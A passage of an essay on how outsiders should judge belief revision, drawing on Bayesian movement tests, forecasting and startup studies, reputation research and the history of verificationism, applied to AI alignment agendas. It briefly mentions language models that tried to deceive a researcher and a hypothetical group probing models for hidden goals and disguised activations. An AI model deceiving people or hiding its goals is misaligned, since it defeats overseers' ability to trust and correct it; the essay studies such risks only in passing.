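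By Bayes' theorem, Dalrymple's drop from 45% to 6.5% was justified only if his evidence was about twelve times as likely in a world where AI does not cause extinction as in one where it does. That evidence came largely from talking to language models. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, he argued to Gabriel Alfour that recent models had grasped what it means to be good and were not merely mirroring human values. Alfour replied that the models regularly tried to deceive him, and that people who talk to a model for hours gradually absorb its associations and standards, which makes their impressions of it less reliable. If Alfour is right, the evidence is far weaker than twelve to one, but no one could have calculated that from Dalrymple's credences alone.

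How much his movement counts against him also depends on where the record starts. Dalrymple told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad's understanding*, that he had not been worried about AI around 2012. He became worried after DeepMind's Go-playing programs showed that a machine could be a superb strategist without any wisdom. He gave no figure for 2012, but if we guess 5%, his credence went from 0.05 to 0.45 and back to 0.065. That is a movement of 0.31, while his uncertainty rose slightly. A Bayesian who starts at 0.05 has an expected total movement of at most 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95), and so at most a 15% chance of reaching 0.31. This is still weak evidence against him, but it is stronger than the evidence from the January drop alone.

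By July 2026 he put the risk below 5%. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained that his view had shifted in 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4. Almost every later model moved him further in the same direction, except Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The drop he announced in January therefore combined a series of smaller changes. Outsiders can still apply the movement result to the announced figures, because a Bayesian's present credence equals the average of her possible later credences, however long the gap between announcements.

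Other people must decide how much Dalrymple's change of mind should affect their own views. Vendrov, who thought Dalrymple understood the risk better than almost anyone, found the new view strange and under-discussed. The podcast notes quote Dalrymple calling his evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". An outsider who accepts this can rely only on Dalrymple's record as a reasoner.

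### Do real beliefs pass the test?

The test becomes much more powerful with many people and many questions, because luck averages out. Augenblick and Rabin first applied it to 3,408 volunteers who gave 593,218 probability estimates for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Careless reporting could explain this only if the errors were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true credence was 0.5.

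Excess movement was also a fairly stable trait. Among forecasters who made more than the average number of estimates, the correlation between a person's excess movement in the first half of the year and in the second was 0.71. If alignment researchers are similar, someone who swung too much on one question will probably swing too much on the next. The result doesn't establish that these forecasters were less accurate than steadier ones, since excess movement doesn't measure accuracy.

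| Source of the probabilities | Events | Movement divided by reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a baseball website's algorithm | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting market | 286,257 | 1.05 |

A Bayesian would score 1 on average. The Fangraphs algorithm moved about 7% too little. It estimates a team's chance of winning from similar situations in roughly the previous ten years. Augenblick and Rabin suggest it could be too cautious if the game has changed since then. The Betfair prices moved about 5% too much, but the excess fell to about 1% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Prices combine the beliefs of many people, which may cancel out some individual overreaction. An alignment group that averaged its members' written credences might get a similar benefit.

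One likely source of excess movement is base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to what one believed before. In the model from *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019), a person with this habit ends up with beliefs that mostly reflect the latest evidence, however much has accumulated. Such a person could read every new paper carefully and still reverse her view after each one.

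Whether people revise too much or too little also depends on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked them to estimate which deck it came from. People changed their estimates too little when the decks differed a lot and too much when the decks were nearly identical, treating the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. In a further experiment, basketball fans overreacted to baskets early in a game and underreacted to baskets near the end, when each one is much stronger evidence of who will win.

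Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in betting on about 260,000 sporting events and in options on the S&P 500. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, and this excess disappeared or reversed as the outcome approached. Alignment researchers often have to judge distant outcomes from weak evidence, such as one model's behaviour in one artificial test. If they resemble the people and markets in these studies, they will tend to revise too much after such evidence and too little after a decisive result.

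### What can an outsider infer from a count of revisions?

Most outsiders don't have a list of credences. They may know only that an agenda has changed its core commitments five times in ten years, and have to infer what sort of group would do that. Bayes' theorem can help with that inference too, though the inputs below are invented.

Suppose there are three types of agenda. Stubborn ones average 0.5 core revisions a decade, responsive ones average 2, and drifting ones average 5. A responsive agenda changes because of evidence, while a drifting one changes with fashion, funding or staff. Before looking at the record, the outsider thinks all three types equally likely. If revisions arrive independently at a steady rate *λ* per decade, the probability of exactly *k* revisions follows the Poisson formula, *λ*ᵏ*e*^(−*λ*)/*k*!. Multiplying by the starting probabilities and rescaling gives these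 results, which may not add to exactly 1 because of rounding:

| Core revisions in ten years | Stubborn | Responsive | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 5 | less than 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

On these assumptions, both intuitions about revision are partly right, because trust in the group's responsiveness rises with the first two revisions and then falls. After a decade with no revisions, "responsive" is about 20 times as likely as "drifting". Each revision multiplies the odds of "drifting" relative to "responsive" by 2.5, so "drifting" becomes more likely than "responsive" at the fourth revision.

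The reasons for the revisions can matter more than their number. Suppose that 70% of a responsive agenda's revisions follow a test that its researchers stated in advance, such as "we will drop this claim if the probes miss more than a third of the planted lies", compared with 20% of a drifting agenda's. Each revision that follows such a test multiplies the odds of "responsive" over "drifting" by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If four of the five revisions followed a stated test, the odds are multiplied by 3.5⁴ × 0.375, or about 56, and the probability of "responsive" rises from 0.17 to about 0.92. If only two of the five did, the probability falls to 0.12.

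The next table shows how much these results depend on the particular numbers by changing one assumption at a time for an agenda with five revisions. It assumes that stubborn agendas follow stated tests as often as responsive ones do. This assumption makes almost no difference because a stubborn agenda would hardly ever revise its core five times.

| Assumption | Probability of "responsive" from the count alone | After learning that four of five followed a stated test |
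|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Responsive agendas average 3 revisions, not 2 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Starting probabilities: 60% responsive, 10% drifting, 30% stubborn | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Starting probabilities: 10% responsive, 60% drifting, 30% stubborn | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Stated tests precede 60% and 30% of revisions, not 70% and 20% | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Stated tests precede 50% and 40% of revisions | 0.17 | 0.29 |

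The number of revisions alone can support almost any conclusion, depending on what the outsider believed at the start. Information about stated tests is more robust, but it loses most of its value if drifting agendas can have them nearly as often as responsive ones. That could happen if the outsider is generous about what counts as a test, or if researchers state so many tests that some result is bound to match whatever they do next.

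The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. In a decade when little evidence arrives, a responsive agenda might revise its core no more often than a stubborn one, so a count of zero revisions would do little to distinguish them. One discovery can also force several changes at once. If Plumbline's researchers learn that models can disguise their activations, they might drop both a claim about hidden goals and the method built on it. The formula would treat those two changes as independent, even though one discovery caused both.

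### Unstated credences and shifting dates

Applying the movement result to an agenda requires numerical credences, but many groups announce only whether they hold a claim. This can badly distort how much their researchers seem to change their minds. Suppose Plumbline endorses a claim whenever its credence is above 0.5. If its credence goes 0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.48, the group publicly reverses itself three times with a total movement of only about 0.005. Under the same rule, another group could go from 0.95 to 0.55 and back, a movement of 0.32, without changing its public position.

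Changes in forecast dates, such as Plumbline's move from 2040 to 2029, are harder to judge than changes in credences. The test works for credences because they can't go below 0 or above 1. Augenblick and Rabin proved that no series of expected values, however erratic, is suspicious by itself, because possible outcomes far outside the range of the series could make it likely. For dates, an outsider also needs to know how uncertain the researchers were, since the expected squared movement in a date equals the expected reduction in its variance.

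If Plumbline's original forecast had a standard deviation of ten years, its variance was 100, and an 11-year change, which is 121 when squared, is unremarkable. If the standard deviation was three years, the variance was 9, and a Bayesian would move that far at most 9/121, or 7%, of the time. When researchers publish only a single year, readers can't tell which case applies.

### Hypotheses that nobody had thought of

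Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising credence in hypotheses a person already has in mind. It doesn't cover a hypothesis she has just thought of, because that hypothesis has no earlier credence to revise. This limit matters for alignment because researchers often change their core commitments after thinking of a new way that things could go wrong.

Suppose Plumbline's researchers once considered only two possibilities, and gave 0.6 to a dangerous model with a hidden goal and 0.4 to no serious danger. Then somebody suggests that many slightly misaligned models could cause a disaster by competing with one another, and the researchers give this 0.3. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when people become aware of new possibilities, they should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. The old credences then shrink to 0.42 and 0.28. The researchers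 have become less confident in the hidden-goal claim without learning any new fact about AI models, and an outsider who tracked only that credence would count the drop as a change of mind.

A more careful group might have reserved some credence in advance, say 0.3, for "something we haven't thought of". It could then have given that 0.3 to the new hypothesis without changing its credence in the others. But nobody can say how likely a test result would be under an unspecified hypothesis, so the group could not have updated the reserved share by Bayes' theorem. It would also have had to guess how many possibilities it was missing.

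Dalrymple's change of view includes a step of this kind. In *Dialogue* he compared two of his older sets of beliefs by how well each predicted today's language models. From 1999 to 2012 he had thought that a machine better than humans in every cognitive domain would also be morally better, and from 2016 to 2023 that strategic ability could develop without morality. He found the evidence far more likely on the earlier view, but he then adopted a third, that strategic ability can develop without morality but the most efficient way to build a capable system involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones. He described his method as close to Bayesian but "without the presumption that one can necessarily generate all plausible hypotheses". This method is reasonable, but he formed his third view after seeing the evidence, so its good fit is weaker evidence for it than if he had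 proposed it in 2016.

### Revising for the sake of reputation

Published beliefs can also differ from private ones. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models managers who want a reputation for learning quickly. Talented managers in the model receive more accurate private information, so early in their careers they have good reason to act boldly on it. Less talented managers can imitate them by overreacting to every new piece of information. Later, talented managers already know a lot and rarely need to make large changes. A large change then suggests that a manager's earlier information was poor, so managers start to change too little.

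The model is about investment decisions, but the incentives could apply to research groups. A young alignment group might announce dramatic changes to look perceptive, while an established one might play down a change its researchers have privately accepted. Five revisions in a group's first decade would then be a weaker sign of drift than five in its third, because even capable groups have a motive to revise too much early on. Ebersole and colleagues found that admitting a mistake can also be good for a reputation. A group that knows this has some reason to admit small errors and stay quiet about large ones.

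### Why predictions made in advance can count for more

The three-type calculation gave a lot of weight to tests stated beforehand. This looks odd on a simple reading of Bayes' theorem, in which the weight of evidence depends only on how probable it is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Neither probability depends on when somebody thought of the hypothesis.

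Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that people who construct a hypothesis to fit data they already have may fit accidents in the data as well as the underlying pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable parts can pass through every point on a graph and still fail to predict the next one. Correctly predicting new data gives outsiders a reason to think the hypothesis captured more than accidents.

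Plumbline's probes show how large the difference can be. Suppose the researchers have ten models, know which ones have a planted goal, and look for a rule that uses the probe readings to sort them correctly. A rule that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If the researchers state one rule in advance and it sorts all ten, luck is an unlikely explanation. If they instead try 1,000 random rules and report the best, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%. The published rule and score could be the same in both cases.

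Hitchcock and Sober concluded that the advantage of prediction can disappear if an outsider can see that researchers guarded against overfitting, for instance by penalising complicated rules. Researchers who used all the available data may even have the better hypothesis, because they had more to learn from. An outsider who knows that Plumbline tried 1,000 rules can allow for that. Doing the same for a revised core commitment is much harder, because researchers seldom publish the versions they rejected.

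## Do people who revise often judge better, and are they trusted more?

Probability theory limits how far a good reasoner's credences should swing, but it can't show whether people who revise a lot are right more often. Forecasting tournaments give some evidence, because every question eventually gets an answer and the organisers can score everyone who made a forecast.

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed a forecasting tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from a US intelligence research agency. The tournament had 481 questions, half of which closed within 81 days. The main sample was 515 people who worked alone and had changed their estimates on at least ten questions. Each forecast got a Brier score, 2 × (1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster assigned to the correct answer. Lower scores are better.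 A forecast that assigns 80% to the correct answer scores 0.08, and one that assigns 50% scores 0.5.

Atanasov and colleagues separately measured how often forecasters changed an estimate and how far they moved it each time. They took both measures from half of each person's questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. The dividing lines in this table are the medians, 1.6 forecasts per question and 19 percentage points per change.

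| Habit | Forecasters | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 164 | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent changes | 93 | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 94 | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 164 | 0.432 |

Making smaller changes and forecasting more often mattered about equally. For a forecaster who was average in other respects, changing a forecast by 10 points at a time instead of 31 was associated with a predicted score of 0.33 instead of 0.39 (lower is better). Making 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.1 was associated with the same improvement.

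The average forecaster made one initial estimate and changed it once, so "frequent" revision here is relative to a low baseline. The 175 "superforecasters", the top 2% from earlier seasons, averaged 5.1 forecasts per question. Among them, small changes predicted accuracy as strongly as in the main sample, but the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and no longer statistically significant. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that past some point extra revisions may stop helping or even do harm.

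### Why small changes go with accuracy

Forecasters who made small changes had better first estimates, so they had less to correct, while those who revised often started out no better than anyone else and finished well ahead. The data don't support the conclusion that people should revise in small steps. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change shrunk by 30%, the final scores got about 4% worse. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger changes than they made.

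Small steps are therefore a sign of a good starting point, and copying them doesn't help someone who started from a bad one. If Plumbline's researchers began with a credence of 0.9 in a false claim and lowered it by 0.03 a year, they would need fourteen years to fall below 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that making smaller changes improves accuracy as well as correlating with it. The organisers randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating. Trained forecasters made 12% smaller changes on average and were more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller changes account for 29% of the improvement in accuracy, though the organisers didn't randomly assign anyone to make smaller changes.

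A track record is still much better evidence than a revision habit. In a model that included a person's past accuracy, that accuracy had several times the weight of either revision habit. Revision habits are most useful when no track record exists, as is usual for an alignment agenda.

### When the whole plan changes

Moving an estimate from 45% to 35% is a much smaller change than replacing a core commitment. Founders make a more comparable change when they switch what their company sells or whom it sells to.

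Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, gave the founders of 116 Italian startups ten training sessions. All the founders learned how to get feedback from the market, and a randomly chosen group also learned to write down a theory of why their business should succeed, derive hypotheses from it and test them. That group later made more "radical pivots", or major changes to the product's appeal or its intended customers, than the other founders did.

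The result about pivots did not hold up when *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. One London founder who sold consumer electronics had a theory that customers want a problem solved and don't care about specifications. He tested it by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and those cards sold much better than the rest.

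In the first trial, the scientific training added 0.26 pivots per firm. None of the later trials found a clear effect on the number of pivots, and the combined estimate was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. But the training seemed to raise the chance that a firm would pivot exactly once by 8.3 percentage points and lower the chance of more than two pivots by 3.7 points. The estimates for pivoting twice or never were too imprecise to tell whether those chances rose or fell.

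The researchers changed their own account, each time with more data or a finer analysis of it. They first reported more pivots. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, the working paper of the replication, reported fewer, and the published article reported a few rather than none or many.

It is much less clear whether a moderate number of changes made the firms more successful. Firms with the scientific training earned about €7,000 more on average, but the researchers randomised the training, not the number of pivots. Across all 759 firms, revenue had a correlation of −0.04 with the number of pivots and about zero with pivoting exactly once. In a supplementary analysis, founders with the scientific training who pivoted did better if they pivoted only once, while the other founders showed no such pattern. This may mean that a change of plan is worth more when it follows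 a test, but founders who pivoted once may have differed in other ways.

The drop in repeated pivots also has another possible explanation. Founders with the scientific training were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their projects, and on average they did so 2.7 weeks sooner, so they had less time to pivot again. Only 6% of firms pivoted more than twice. The trials give a decent reason to teach people to test their plans, but very little reason to prefer an agenda revised twice to one revised four times.

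### How audiences treat a failed claim

People think fairly well of scientists who admit error, as the earlier figures from Ebersole and colleagues showed for researchers who report failing to reproduce their own results. The same survey covered failures found by somebody else. Respondents rated the original researcher's ethics higher if he or she agreed that the result might be wrong, or ran a follow-up study to find out why the results differed, than if the replication had succeeded. Criticising the replication lowered the researcher's standing.

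Ebersole and colleagues got similar answers from 313 psychology researchers, though the researchers were more forgiving of a scientist who simply moved on to other questions. They admired a scientist with dull but certain results more than one with exciting but uncertain results, but expected the second to have a better chance of getting and keeping a job.

Scientists seem to expect more damage to their reputations than they would suffer. Fetterman and Sassenberg asked some of 281 scientists to imagine that one of their own findings had failed to replicate, and the rest to imagine this about someone else's. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means more damage, the first group expected 2.87 and the second reported 2.24. The advantage of admitting error was smaller in the second group, which rated the damage at 2.09 for admitting error and 2.38 for insisting that the effect was real.

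These were imagined cases, and many participants came from Twitter and professional mailing lists, where supporters of replication may have been overrepresented. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* argues that the fear may be well founded. It cites Ebersole and colleagues, whose respondents did rate X lower when someone else's replication failed and X didn't respond well.

### How audiences treat a broken commitment

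Audiences judge leaders more harshly for changing a position they first defended on moral grounds. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) found that people regard moral stances as stronger commitments than practical ones and think leaders should not break them. According to the American Psychological Association, a moral stance wins a leader approval at first. But if the leader later changes position, audiences consider the leader more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than one whose original argument was practical. The effect appeared even among people who agreed with the new position. It was not significant in every one of the fifteen studies, so the conclusion depends on pooling them.

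The reason for the change made some difference. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a version in which the leader changed their mind after a transformative event, such as spending time with a death row inmate. Participants found this leader more courageous but just as hypocritical. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that leaders did not lose support when outside forces had left them no choice.

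A second line of research concerns "escalation of commitment", which means putting more into a failing project after having already invested in it. Umphres (2020) reported two experiments with 2,198 participants in which observers placed 29% more trust in people who escalated than in people who pulled out. Those who escalated were in fact 15% more trustworthy. In separate experiments by Umphres, observers also rated them as more competent, warmer and more confident. This pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment.

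*Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2022), the published version of the trust experiments, also reports that people escalated their commitment as often in private as in public. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed how others would judge them. If so, a research group could stick with a failing claim for the sake of its reputation without anyone in the group intending to.

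### Where trust and merit come apart

Sticking with a commitment is reasonable evidence that someone will be loyal to others, but poor evidence of good judgement, because the money already spent on a project has no bearing on whether the next payment is worthwhile. Umphres's observers took it as evidence of both. The founders whom Camuffo and colleagues trained to test their ideas abandoned projects more often and earned more on average, so the training encouraged a habit that Umphres's observers would probably have marked down. An alignment group that keeps funding a failed line of work may therefore look both loyal and competent when it has shown only loyalty.

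The gap is wider for absolute statements. Across five preregistered studies with 3,080 participants, *Being Dishonest About Dishonesty* compared people who said lying is never acceptable and then lied with people who said it is sometimes acceptable and then lied. Participants treated the first group better, even though only the second group's words matched their conduct. An alignment group that calls its core claim certain might likewise win more trust than one that gives it a credence of 0.7, even if both later drop the claim. This is an extrapolation, since the studies were about honesty, not science.

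Audiences can also be too generous to people who revise. In the study by Ebersole and colleagues, respondents became slightly more confident in the original result when Researcher X ran a follow-up after a failed replication, even though they weren't told what the follow-up found. Running another study is to X's credit, but it doesn't support the claim until the results are known. Researchers could likewise raise confidence in their alignment agenda by announcing a "fundamental rethink" they have not yet done.

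Publicly pledging to change course if a stated condition occurs seems to bring trust closer to merit. Kristal and Dorison (2024) tested such pledges in nine preregistered experiments with 7,759 participants, reported in *Precommitment can allow decision makers to maintain trust when de-escalating commitment*. In *Research Explores How to Maintain Trust When Pivoting From Failing Projects*, from Georgetown's McDonough School of Business, Dorison gives the example of a manager who announces that the team will switch strategies if a campaign hasn't reached a certain level of sales after three months. The manager can then make the switch and keep the team's trust. The researchers had expected that teaching people why past spending shouldn't count would be enough, but this did little.

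Surprise may be part of the reason. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) advises people who may contradict themselves to make the contradiction less surprising so that they seem less hypocritical. Stating the conditions for a revision in advance makes it less surprising, and also makes it better evidence of responsiveness.

However, Dorison and Kristal found that precommitment made leaders seem less confident at the start of a project and left their followers less motivated. A new alignment group looking for money and staff therefore has a reason not to say what would change its mind, just when saying so would be most informative.

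### From quick forecasts to untested foundations

The results on accuracy come from settings where people soon found out whether they were right. Tournament forecasters could see their scores and rankings during the season, and founders could see whether customers were buying. A researcher who claims that future AI models will hide their goals may wait years to find out, and until then has no comparable feedback to correct a habit of revising too much or too little.

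Of the tournament questions, 73% asked whether something would happen by a deadline and ended with no change. On these, a forecaster could do well by trimming an estimate as the deadline approached, which produces small, frequent changes almost automatically. On the remaining questions, the link between small changes and accuracy was about a third as strong and not statistically significant, although only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply where evidence arrives in a few highly informative pieces, as in drug trials. The release of a much more capable AI model could be evidence of that sort, and a large revision after it might be reasonable.

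Core revisions are also hard to place in the table of forecasting habits. Many groups announce only whether they hold a claim, not how confident they are in it, so one large public change may be the last of many small private ones.

The finding that revision habits are stable may carry over better. When each forecaster's questions were split into two halves, the correlation between the halves was 0.98 for how often the forecaster revised and 0.79 for how far. Plumbline's researchers could publish forecasts on questions that will be settled within months, such as whether their probes will catch at least two-thirds of the planted lies in the next model. An outsider could then score the forecasts and see how the researchers respond to surprises. The record would be evidence about their judgement, though a good score on six-month questions wouldn't show that their account of the long-term danger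 is correct.

Atanasov and colleagues suggest that revision patterns could also be used to assess whole fields. They point out that nutrition science has swung sharply on the relative risks of saturated fat and sugar, and think this may reflect a shortage of reliable evidence. Large swings in alignment could have the same cause. If so, finding better tests would help more than replacing the researchers with better forecasters, and an outsider would have reason to doubt the steadier agendas too, since their researchers work from the same evidence.

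## What happened when philosophers kept repairing a central claim?

Decisive evidence is even scarcer in philosophy than in nutrition science, because philosophers seldom run experiments. They usually test a definition by looking for counterexamples, cases it misclassifies. Lakatos wanted revisions to yield new predictions that come true. The nearest equivalent in philosophy is a revised definition that gives the right answer in cases its author hadn't considered, or that helps with a different problem.

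### The criterion of meaning

In the 1920s and 1930s the logical empiricists, a group of philosophers and scientists centred on Vienna, tried to end metaphysics, by which they meant claims about a reality beyond all possible experience. They held that such claims were meaningless rather than false. To show this, they needed a rule that would count the statements of science as meaningful and exclude ones like "the Absolute is lazy". They exempted analytic statements, which are true by logic or definition, from this rule.

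The members of the Vienna Circle never agreed on a single version of verificationism. Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, finds that their versions shared only the aim of making metaphysics impossible and a restriction to cognitive meaning, the part of a sentence's meaning that determines whether it is true. The strictest version came from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who told two members of the group in December 1929 that a statement nobody could ever verify completely had no meaning. By that rule, a law such as "all men are mortal" is meaningless, because no finite number of observations can prove it. Moritz Schlick accepted this result and reclassified laws as instructions for forming statements. Rudolf Carnap had allowed incomplete verification in 1928, then adopted Wittgenstein's view, and returned to his earlier one in about 1931.

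In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer dismissed the idea that laws were an important kind of nonsense as "simply an attempt to hedge". Requiring that observation could conclusively refute a statement would not help either, because no finite set of observations could refute "there is at least one red swan", and none could prove or refute "every liquid has a boiling point" (University of Notre Dame, *Verificationism*, 2011).

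Ayer therefore asked only that a statement make some difference to what people can observe. A statement *S* is meaningful if there are other premises *P* and an observation statement *O* such that

*S* and *P* together entail *O*, but *P* alone does not.

This version readmitted laws, statements about the past and statements about electrons. Unfortunately, it also admitted everything else, because Ayer had put no limit on *P*. Isaiah Berlin made the objection in 1938. Let *S* be "the Absolute is lazy", let *O* be "this is white", and let *P* be "if *S*, then *O*". Then

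*S* ∧ (*S* → *O*) entails *O*, but *S* → *O* alone does not.

*Relevance and Verification* (Blumson, 2020) sets out how the philosopher David Lewis later closed a small gap in this proof. Suppose *S* → *O* entailed *O* for every observation statement *O*. Since ¬*S* entails *S* → *O* in standard logic, ¬*S* would then entail every observation statement, including both "it's light" and "it's dark". That would make ¬*S* a contradiction and *S* a truth of logic. So every statement is either factual or a truth of logic, and none counts as nonsense.

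In the 1946 second edition, Ayer conceded that the criterion was "far too liberal" and restricted the extra premises. A statement was now directly verifiable if it was an observation statement, or if it entailed a further observation statement when combined with others. It was indirectly verifiable if, together with extra premises, it entailed a directly verifiable statement that those premises did not entail alone. Each extra premise had to be analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable, so Berlin's conditional no longer qualified.

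The logician Alonzo Church refuted this version in a two-page review of the second edition (1949). Take any three observation statements of which none entails another, say *O*₁ ("it is hot"), *O*₂ ("the bell is ringing") and *O*₃ ("the lamp is on"). For any statement *S*, however absurd, form

*N* = (¬*O*₁ ∧ *O*₂) ∨ (*O*₃ ∧ ¬*S*).

If *N* and *O*₁ are both true, the left half of *N* is false, so the right half holds and *O*₃ follows. Since *O*₁ alone doesn't entail *O*₃, *N* is directly verifiable. If *N* and *S* are both true, the right half is false, so the left half holds and *O*₂ follows. This makes *S* indirectly verifiable unless *N* entails *O*₂ by itself. If it does, so does its right half, *O*₃ ∧ ¬*S*. Since *O*₃ alone doesn't entail *O*₂, ¬*S* is directly verifiable. So either *S* or its denial always passes, and a statement whose denial is meaningful must be meaningful too.

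Carl Hempel, himself a logical empiricist, reviewed the whole sequence in *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950) and added a simpler objection to Ayer's repair. If a statement passes, it still passes with "and the Absolute is perfect" added to the end, because the longer statement entails everything the shorter one does. Hempel thought it useless to keep looking for a criterion that tests individual sentences by what they entail.

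Carnap had already taken a different approach in *Testability and Meaning* (1936). He argued that philosophers had put the question wrongly, and described a series of possible languages for science, each with its own testability requirement. This work led to a discovery about scientific terms, which Hempel illustrates with temperature. Suppose we define "*x* is at 20 degrees" as "if a thermometer touches *x*, it reads 20". In standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so an object that no thermometer touches would be at 20 degrees, and at every other temperature too. Carnap instead put the condition first: if a thermometer touches *x*, then *x* is at 20 degrees if and only if the thermometer reads 20. This gives the term only part of its meaning, and scientists can add more when they invent other ways of measuring temperature.

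Hempel built on this and proposed that a sentence is meaningful if it can be translated into a suitable empiricist language. He doubted that too in remarks he added when the essay was reprinted. He thought that significance belonged to whole systems of sentences, and that the sharp line between sense and nonsense had "lost its promise and fertility". He preferred to compare theories by simplicity, predictive power and support from evidence, all of which come in degrees.

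### Did the criterion finally fail?

Most histories end there, but Carnap produced another version in 1956, and some philosophers think it can be made to work. This version tests terms before sentences. A term such as "electron" is meaningful if some sentence containing it makes a difference to what a theory predicts, and a sentence is meaningful if all its terms are. Church's trick then fails because "the Absolute" contributes nothing to the prediction.

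David Kaplan, in *Significance and Analyticity*, called Carnap's attempt the most notable so far, then raised a new difficulty. If a theory replaces one meaningful term with a pair of new terms that always occur together, neither new term yields a prediction alone, so both fail Carnap's test. Richard Creath answered in 1976 by letting terms qualify as meaningful in groups. Peter Achinstein had meanwhile shown that a term could pass in one formulation of a theory and fail in a logically equivalent one. Gerhard Schurz answered in 1991 by counting a term as meaningful only if the theory needs it to unify what people observe.

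Surovell, in *Empirical Significance, Predictive Power, and Explication*, thinks that both answers succeed and can be combined. He also defends James Justus, who argued in 2014 that the pessimists had concentrated on Ayer's versions and had few good objections to the later ones. But Surovell objects that the combined criterion would ban from science terms that shorten calculations without adding predictions, even though scientists have good reason to use them.

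Lutz (2014), in *Carnap on Empirical Significance*, goes further and argues that one of Carnap's approaches succeeded. Under its assumptions, the old requirements of verifiability, falsifiability and translatability are equivalent, even though they had looked like rivals. However, the logical empiricists had set out to show that metaphysical statements are meaningless, and on this approach they are analytic instead, so they have no empirical content but still have meaning. Blumson defends Ayer's first version of the criterion by replacing standard logic with one in which premises must be relevant to conclusions. He also lists dozens of papers on repairs to Ayer's criterion and reports no consensus that any of them works.

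Philosophers kept the link between meaning and testing throughout. As *The Unimportance of Semantics* (1990) observes, a single counterexample could make Carnap revise his account of testing, but he could still keep the link. Successive revisions made room for scientific laws, gave a better account of terms like "temperature", and provided a way to judge terms by their role in a theory. These gains were mostly in understanding science. The campaign against metaphysics got weaker, and if Lutz is right, philosophers saved the criterion by giving up the purpose for which its inventors wanted it.

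An observer could have seen part of this in 1947. Reviewing the second edition that year, Bertrand Russell rightly praised the "admirable candour" of Ayer's new introduction, although Church refuted the repaired criterion two years later. The introduction admitted that the criterion would not eliminate metaphysics without detailed analyses of particular metaphysical arguments, so a careful reader already knew that it could do less than Ayer had promised in 1936. That reader also knew that Berlin had defeated the first version with one line of logic, which was a good reason to let logicians examine the second before relying on it.

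### The analysis of knowledge

Philosophers had often taken knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is justified, but it is true by luck, and almost all philosophers agree that he doesn't know it.

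The obvious repair was to add a fourth condition, and in the same year Michael Clark proposed that a person's grounds must contain nothing false. This excludes Smith, who relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. Roderick Chisholm then described a man who mistakes a distant dog for a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is a real sheep elsewhere in the field, out of the man's sight. The man hardly reasoned at all, so he seems not to have reasoned from anything false, though a defender of Clark can say that he tacitly assumed the animal was a sheep.

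Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that knowledge requires the fact to cause the belief. The hidden sheep didn't cause the man's belief, so he doesn't know. Goldman himself published the best-known counterexample in 1976 and credited it to Carl Ginet. In it, Henry is driving through a district full of barn façades that look just like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn and believes it is one. The barn caused his belief, but he would have believed the same of any façade. Goldman replaced the simple causal account with one in which knowledge depends on being able to tell the relevant possibilities apart.

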